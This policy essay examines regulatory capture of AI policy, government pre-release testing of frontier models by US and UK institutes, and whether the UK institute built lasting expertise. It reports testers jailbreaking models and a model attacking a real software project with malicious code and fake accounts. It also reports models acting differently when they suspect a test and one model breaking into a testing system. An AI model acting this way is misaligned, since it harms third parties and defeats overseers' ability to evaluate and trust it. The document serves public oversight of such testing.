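In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in news reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss articles. They also read research on industries such as tobacco and oil, and listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, hype, "playing victim" and disregard for existing laws.

They then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. To find these, they searched for news about AI policy in the US, the EU and the UK, narrowed more than 24,000 results to 181 relevant Reuters articles, and sampled from those.

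The 100 articles contained 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The most common kinds involved shaping public debate or evading the law. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. There were also ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry or holding roles in both: six in the US, three in the UK and one in France.

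Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44 and had none in common for the remaining 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. This is a legitimate method, but with so much initial disagreement, another team might well have reached a different total.

The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of articles from the experts' collection and 3% of those from Reuters. The filter for Reuters headlines included "antitrust" and the names of several large technology companies, which may partly explain why so many articles were about companies accused of breaking the law.

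A larger problem is that the 249 instances need not be cases of capture in Wei's sense. A company ignoring a privacy law counts as an instance even if a regulator then punishes the company, which would suggest that the regulator was not captured. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent or causes of capture, and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their evidence supports the more modest conclusion that reporting on AI policy in these places often describes conduct that could lead to capture.

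### Are safety rules especially easy to capture?

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, by which he means powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The subject is technically complex, the stakes are high and a few large companies hold much of the power. Together, these conditions could make capture easier, because few outsiders can tell whether a proposed safeguard is necessary, few politicians want to oppose a precaution against disaster, and a large developer can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. Metcalf also criticises existing proposals for preventing capture.

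Most of Wei's interviewees worried about the opposite outcome. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to weaken competition, and one of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A voluntary phase could help large developers either by delaying law or by producing standards that they already meet and that a later law imposes on everyone. The former congressional staffer thought some companies wanted such a law because they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up.

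### The charge against philanthropies and safety groups

Other critics think that wealthy donors and AI safety advocates did more than companies to shape policy. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". In the original story, Baptists campaign on moral grounds to ban alcohol sales, and bootleggers quietly support the ban because it is good for business. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who may be sincere and still help established companies obtain rules that suit them.

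Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, while holding senior White House roles in 2021 and 2022, used a law for borrowing outside specialists to bring in Benjamin Buchanan to work on AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Matheny had been founding director. The charity Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, also a major early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Buchanan helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz claimed that large AI companies were using staff borrowed this way to influence policy "from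 the inside".

Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared view does not prove that the donor dictated it. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The episode is weak evidence about voluntary phases, because export controls are binding law and Buchanan joined the White House before any AI safety institute existed.

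Critics on the left see donors and companies as allies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of technology companies, argues in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* that philanthropic and government interest in extreme risks strengthened governments' ties with the industry and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. It adds that the British and American institutes developed many of their standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. The companies' involvement does not show who had the final say.

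Independent evaluators face similar accusations. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. One of its lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Critics also object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement long concerned about extreme risks from AI. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Curi also reports a more general defence from companies and safety officials, who say that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

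The field is small. Matheny now runs RAND, where Wei worked on the interview study. This connection shows how hard it would be to find an AI policy expert with no ties to anyone in these disputes, though it is no reason to dismiss the study. A government could more easily require evaluators to disclose their ties and keep them off cases where the ties are close.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and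 their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

According to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the bill would give a federal judge, instead of an agency, the power to halt a model, and would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

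AI safety advocates were among the bill's strongest critics. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He says Anthropic's bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He also worries that if Congress passed a weak law, it would not return to the subject for a long time.

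Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill contained "sensible policies" from a framework for which the company had been lobbying federal and state legislators since June. After the backlash, the company said it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Yew and Judge compare AI evaluation with credit rating. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to rate them well. A ban on paying for a particular result would not remove this incentive if developers could choose their evaluators, because a strict evaluator might not get hired again.

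The draft is an example of influence under Wei's definition, but not yet of capture, because Congress has not passed it. Its wording also mirrors Californian law, so the developer did not invent all of its terms. The backlash is some evidence against the simplest version of the bootleggers-and-Baptists story, because the supposed Baptists attacked the company they were meant to be helping. But they could do so only because someone leaked the text. An expert at a European think tank told Wei that the stage before a proposal exists may be the most important for influence, since it determines what the draft law looks like. Anthropic was already at work at that stage, while most of its critics did not know that a text existed.

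### Expertise as the remedy

The main reply to these concerns is that governments need their own experts to resist developers. A legislator who receives a company's draft bill needs someone who can say whether the bill's definition of an imminent risk would ever apply. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in government, including full funding for NIST, so that officials rely less on industry. Yew and Judge also think technical expertise is important for checking companies' claims. Without an institute, officials would still need information, and developers would willingly provide it.

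An AI safety institute can therefore both reduce capture and enable it. An engineer who can spot a developer's misleading test may have learned how while working for that developer, and may go back. Wei and colleagues accept that limits on moving between government and industry have to be balanced against the government's need for talent. One of their interviewees also thought that technical staff in congressional offices made the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. That could be because experts prevent mistakes or because they absorb the industry's caution about rules, and it is difficult to tell which from the outside.

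An institute would depend less on developers if it had public money, competitive salaries, a right to publish and a legal right of access. Wei and colleagues also suggest reporting requirements, which would let officials verify what companies tell them, and earlier involvement for groups outside industry. Several of these measures require legislation. If the critics are right, a voluntary phase creates an institute that needs legal protection from developers, but it also gives developers more opportunity to argue that no law is necessary.

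### How to recognise capture

Growth in an institute's staff, budget and number of tests cannot settle the argument, because both sides expect it. The capture view is more distinctive in what it predicts officials will do with their knowledge. If that view is right, government tests will mostly cover the dangers in developers' own safety frameworks, even after evidence of other serious harms appears. Institutes will rarely publish results that embarrass a cooperating developer, and an institute that does so will find it harder to get access the next time it asks. Experienced staff will leave for developers more often than for regulators.

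If developers are using the voluntary phase to avoid binding rules, we would expect ministers to cite testing agreements as a reason not to legislate, and companies to support regulation less as the threat of it fades. AI Now describes something like this in the US, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential" but within 15 months was lobbying against what AI Now calls a minor safety provision.

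When laws do arrive, a good test of capture is whether they make leading developers do anything burdensome that they were not already doing. Whether the laws contain developers' terms is weaker evidence, since officials may copy a term because it is good or because they know no other. If the laws do add such a requirement, and officials chose it because of something they found in testing, the capacity view is the better explanation. If the laws mostly turn the largest companies' existing practices into obligations, and officials rejected stricter options that their own evidence supported, capture becomes much more likely.

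## What do governments learn from voluntary model testing, and what do they not see?

In a voluntary test, officials can examine only what the developer agrees to show them. How much they learn therefore depends on details such as how long they can test the model and whether its safeguards are switched on.

### What the agreements cover

Under the August 2024 agreements, the US AI Safety Institute would get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

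NIST did not announce how long the institute would have each model, what it had to keep confidential or who could publish the results. Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full agreements were not public. She added that the announcement did not define which results would call for action or set any consequences for a company that ignored a bad one.

The American institute has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements with those three companies date from May 2026. They cover testing before and after release, and they let developers supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.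 Removing the safeguards lets testers learn what a model could do if those safeguards failed, rather than mostly what an ordinary user could get from it.

In 2023, leading developers pledged to let the UK's new AI institute (AISI) test their models. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes independent testing before and after release, with developers using the findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so developers also decide how much access it gets. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

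Anthropic later gave both governments more access. It says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it supplied prototypes of its safeguards before they went live, so that testers could attack them while they could still be changed. It concluded that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. This claim is plausible, although a company has reasons to praise an arrangement it has chosen to join.

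### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. They ran separate tests of its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the results with those of the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

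The American institute tested Claude on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks. Claude did worse than human experts at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well at reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, but only when testers gave it programming tools, so officials who tested it without them would have underestimated it.

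The British institute did not publish its biology results or say why. Publishing them could have helped someone misuse the model, so the omission does not show that Anthropic objected.

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model had to find a piece of text hidden in a target system. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. British experts rated their challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. The apprentice level, for example, means one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

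| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| UK: 29 hacking challenges for technical people who are new to cybersecurity | 90% | 82% |
| UK: 14 hacking challenges at apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% is the best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
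| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are tiny. There were only 14 apprentice-level challenges, so the gap between 36% and 29% is about one challenge. The American test of 40 challenges also had a gap of one challenge, but in the other direction.

The safeguard results were clearer. Both institutes usually got past the safeguards using jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The American institute used public jailbreaks, and the British one added some of its own.

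US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that their results did not show whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They examined a few areas for a limited period, and expected users to find better ways to improve the model's performance and evade its safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, so a bigger budget might have revealed greater abilities. They tuned their software mainly for Claude, which made comparisons with OpenAI's models less reliable.

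The British testers also found faults in their own methods. A programming tool kept timing out, and ambiguous instructions sometimes led the model to submit correct answers in the wrong format. The testers fixed the tool, counted those answers as correct and rewrote the instructions. On some tasks the model had failed, they gave it hints or corrected it midway to measure how much human help it needed. Supporters of voluntary phases hope officials will get this kind of practice. The institutes got more that December, when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. NIST reported that those tests covered the same areas except safeguards.

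Governments learned the results before the public did. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release and published their report four weeks after it.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes much harder tests than those of 2024. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview's average success rate was 73%, a stricter measure than succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

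Real attacks involve many steps, so AISI had also built simulated networks for models to attack. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

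Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against good defences. The model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit, so the scores probably understated its ability.

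AISI tested a newer version a month later. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

The 2026 tests were much more useful to a government. In 2024 the institutes learned that a new model was roughly as good at hacking as its rivals, and that people could get past its safeguards. In 2026 AISI learned that a model could carry out an entire attack by itself, and it used the finding to urge organisations to improve their basic security. It had also tested enough models to measure progress over time. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos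 becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports.

AISI also needed Anthropic's cooperation more in 2026 than it had for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone could use that model after its release, so officials could have learned most of the same things a few weeks later. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general release, so Whittlestone and Clark's proposal to test products that any customer can buy would not have covered it.

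AISI's published account of Mythos Preview covers only hacking and leaves out when AISI received the model and how long AISI had it.

### What testers do not normally see

Testers can learn little from a model's answers and actions about the data and methods its developer used to train it, which would help them interpret the results. The British institute wrote 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately in 2024, partly because a model might have seen public ones in training. Testers could check whether it had if they could search the training data.

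Pre-deployment testing can also miss models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's unreleased models and its internal use of AI, but Anthropic wrote the report itself and decided what to redact from the public version. Internal models matter more than they used to. UK AISI argued in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their systems. A test shortly before release may come too late to catch these risks.

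Officials also do not automatically hear about incidents inside a company. They know a great deal about one incident from July 2026 because it happened in AISI's own tests. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge with internet access and without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

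If the same thing had happened in a developer's own tests, officials would have learned of it only if the developer, a victim or an outside investigator told them. As Haven noted in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to disclose safety problems publicly, although both published safety documents.

Tests also do not show why a company decides to release a model. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after receiving the institutes' initial findings. This may have been reasonable, since, as NIST acknowledged, a developer can use protections other than the safeguards the institutes tested. But test scores do not show what the company did with the findings or what result would have made it wait, and officials need to know both if they want to write rules about releases.

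### Late, shallow and refused access

Access was patchy from the start. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let the UK's institute test models before release, according to Haven. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that April that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Haven reported that the difficulties included finding a secure way to share models with several governments, fitting testing into launch schedules, and protecting trade secrets. Later that year, OpenAI let the UK and US institutes test o1 before its release.

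In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model and added that "they're American companies".

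Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It said at the time that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

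The White House soon reversed its request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal, but AISI probably lacked access to Mythos 5.1 for longer.

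After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI had meanwhile paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most testing around the beginning of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For much of September, then, it could not have run some of its most important tests, even on a model it had access to.

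These are only the cases that became public. A developer that gives testers less time or an older version of a model may never have to explain why to anyone outside government.

### Models that suspect a test

Even with excellent access, a test result can mislead officials if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. It is part of a wider problem with monitorability, which is how easily people can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),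 a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model that considers this possibility may still decide that the situation is real, or behave the same way regardless. But suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and 10% when it does not. These numbers are invented. If it suspects a test in 96% of the tasks that officials give it, they will see it misbehave in

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

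of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, it will misbehave there in

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 10% = 9.1%

of tasks, or nearly seven times as often. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this. Officials would only get a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

A model might also behave worse in a test than in real use if it thinks nothing in the test is real. In AISI's replications of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that its justifications for this belief were invalid. Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a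 model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, but disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew about the tests. Anthropic's published figures do not settle the question. Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice in 35% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.1 and 43% of those of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company has barely estimated how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

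Tests of ability suffer less from this problem than tests of behaviour. A model that completes a 32-step attack is able to do so, whether or not it identified the task as a test. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model that identified the task as a likely test might have held back. Successes can also mislead if models cheat. UK AISI reported that in one of its hacking tests, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. Testers therefore have to check how a model got its score, which takes skilled staff and a good view of what the model did.

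### Why developers share some things and not others

Under the bargaining model, developers should share what does them little harm and withhold what makes a law more likely. Some of the evidence does not fit this. Developers have given governments deeper access since 2024, and removing safeguards makes an embarrassing result more likely. In August 2026, AISI published an account of Mythos 5's misconduct. Anthropic responded with its own detailed investigation and later let AISI test Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after AISI's account appeared, but the White House had asked it to and had made the same request to OpenAI, so retaliation is an unlikely explanation.

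The bargaining model can explain some of this cooperation, because a developer may agree to a test before it knows what testers will find. A developer may also benefit from some alarming results. If a government institute confirms that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, the model may appeal to customers who want to find weaknesses in their own software.

Time, staff and security better explain how thorough the tests were. The institutes said in 2024 that longer access and more resources would have made their conclusions more robust. Two years later, AISI's most dangerous tests stopped because of its own inadequate security rather than any developer's actions.

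These practical limits do less to explain which subjects the tests leave out. A list of serious incidents, or a few pages on why a company decided to release a model, would take little staff time and create less of a security risk than handing over an unreleased model without safeguards. Yet developers share the model more readily than this information. Fear of regulation is a plausible reason, since the information could strengthen the case for it, but the institutes may not have asked, or unpublished agreements may already cover some of it. Reluctance to share training data is weaker evidence of this fear, because the data contains valuable trade secrets that a developer would want to protect even if no law were likely.

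Neither explanation fits what happened in September 2026, when American policy interrupted AISI's access. The bargaining model includes only one government, but AISI depends on companies that answer to the American one. Even the statutory access that British MPs want might not have helped if the White House had told those companies to refuse.

AISI could learn more about developers' motives by asking each one for a confidential list of serious incidents and a short explanation of each major release. A company that already gives AISI its most dangerous models could not easily cite limited time, limited staff or security concerns as reasons to refuse.

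## Has the UK's institute turned access into lasting expertise?

The UK is the strongest case for the view that voluntary phases build regulatory capacity. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) started with far more money than its American counterpart and has lasted through two changes of prime minister. Labour promised a law on frontier AI before it won the 2024 election, so ministers had an obvious use for what AISI learned.

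### People and money

AISI had £100 million and dozens of researchers in October 2024. Kanishka Narayan (2026), speaking as Minister for Artificial Intelligence, said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had over a hundred technical staff.

In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top of that range, more than half the pay was a technical allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. Developers pay much more, but the allowance lets AISI hire people whom most government departments could not afford. The allowance is probably also easier to cut than a salary.

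The number of staff does not show how long they stay. A hundred experts could be a stable team, or each could spend a year or two in government before joining a developer. If most leave quickly, the state keeps only what they wrote down or taught their colleagues. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that AISI's work had depended on access to talent and on companies' cooperation, and that both needed protection.

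AISI has coped well with political upheaval. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department that had housed it. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes him as scattering responsibility for technology policy across government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. AISI kept publishing during these months. Narayan, previously a junior minister in the old department, kept responsibility for AI and began attending cabinet.

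Still, AISI has no statute of its own, so a prime minister who lost interest could close it about as easily as Burnham closed the department.

### Inspect and the trend reports

AISI's most durable product is probably Inspect, the testing software it released in May 2024. Inspect is open source, so anyone can use it or change it. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, usually with the correct answers, and chooses how the model will attempt them. The model might give a single reply or take dozens of steps with a web browser and a command line inside an isolated computer. A scoring program, another AI model or a person then marks the result. Inspect logs each step, so evaluators can check whether a model solved a hacking challenge or exploited a mistake in it. They can also run the same test on another company's model without rewriting it.

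METR, the non-profit evaluator, began moving from its own testing software to Inspect. Other countries' institutes can also use Inspect without paying AISI or asking permission, which may help small institutes more than occasional joint tests would.

Inspect will still work after the people who wrote it leave, but a regulator could not regulate with the software alone. Someone has to write biology tasks that resemble real laboratory work, decide how much to spend on each attempt and judge which scores indicate danger. AISI also keeps some of its tasks private. Much of its expertise therefore remains with its staff.

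AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brought together two years of test results. AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so took about 40 times as much expert effort for one model as for another released six months earlier. These results would be useful to anyone drafting a law, because they suggest that developers can make safeguards much harder to break but could not meet a rule requiring unbreakable ones.

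### Who used the results?

Ministers and regulators may not use an institute's research, even if it is excellent. Developers clearly used some of AISI's findings, since they fixed weaknesses its testers had found. The best evidence that ministers used the findings comes from late 2026.

*Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September (Narayan, 2026), cited AISI's estimate of how quickly AI's hacking abilities were growing. It also described the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the one in AISI's own tests.

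On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham to warn him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. The next day he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then set out four principles, according to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published:

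- people should keep control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts should check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from bad actors

Burnham, the prime minister, made AISI's judgement public and used it to justify a change of policy. But he said conversations with other leaders and with leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had also prompted him to intervene. He also mentioned that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He might have made a similar speech without AISI, though he would have had less evidence of his own to check the companies' warnings against.

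There is much less evidence that AISI has strengthened sector regulators. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April 2026, Narayan (2026) said that AISI's role was to build evidence about risks for government decisions. He also said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that the government had promised to help regulators improve their abilities. Five months later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found a "patchy and confused" legal landscape in which many regulators dealt with some of AI's harms but nobody coordinated their work. The Alan Turing Institute had found something similar in 2022, before AISI existed.

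The human rights committee was concerned about harms such as discriminatory profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places, but AISI has mostly studied hacking, biology, autonomous action and safeguards. Critics of voluntary phases predict this pattern, because developers' own safety frameworks cover similar dangers. An innocent explanation is that the government created AISI for advanced models and national security, and left discrimination to other bodies. Either way, AISI's expertise would not help much with a law on the harms that worried the committee.

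### The bill that did not come

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had already said that Labour would put the voluntary codes for frontier AI on a statutory footing and require developers to release their safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. In November 2024 he said that a law would make the companies' testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

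This was almost exactly the sequence supporters of voluntary phases hope for. But in June 2025 the government delayed the bill by at least a year because it wanted a broader one that also covered copyright. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, did not include an AI bill.

AISI's own measurements show how much can change during a delay like this. If the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete doubles every five months, as Narayan told Parliament it had since late 2024, then over the 18 months from June 2025 to December 2026 it grows by a factor of

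2^(18/5) ≈ 12

The true figure may be higher, since the most recent models exceeded that trend.

Pressure for a law grew in September 2026. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The human rights committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

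At the Labour conference that autumn, however, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it did not have the energy or data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but the developer is unlikely to be committing a crime. Even if Narayan were right, limits on building models in Britain would do nothing about the American models that British people use, which are also the ones AISI mostly tests.

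In his October speech, Narayan gave a better reason to build expertise. He said early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate with four inspectors. But the Factory Act of that year gave those inspectors the right to enter factories and make rules, and AISI has no equivalent statutory powers. Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", without committing to an AI bill.

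The government has made some progress through its cybersecurity bill. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reports that parliamentarians complained in July 2026 that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole". By October the government had proposed its clause on inspecting AI companies. AISI has measured hacking more thoroughly than any other danger, so its evidence may have helped. The summer's incidents may have helped too, and they would have alarmed ministers whether or not Britain had an institute.

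### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence for its report on 13 October. It first heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

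In the report, published on 18 November, the MPs called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise. They also concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that AISI would see new models before release, that companies would disclose incidents, or that anyone would act when AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

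The table lists the committee's ten gaps. The right-hand column is an assessment based on AISI's current work and does not come from the committee.

| Gap | What AISI can contribute without a new law |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Measurements of what models can do |
| No statutory power of access to models | Tests of the models that developers share |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Checks on safeguards, if the developer agrees |
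| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Advice on good practice |
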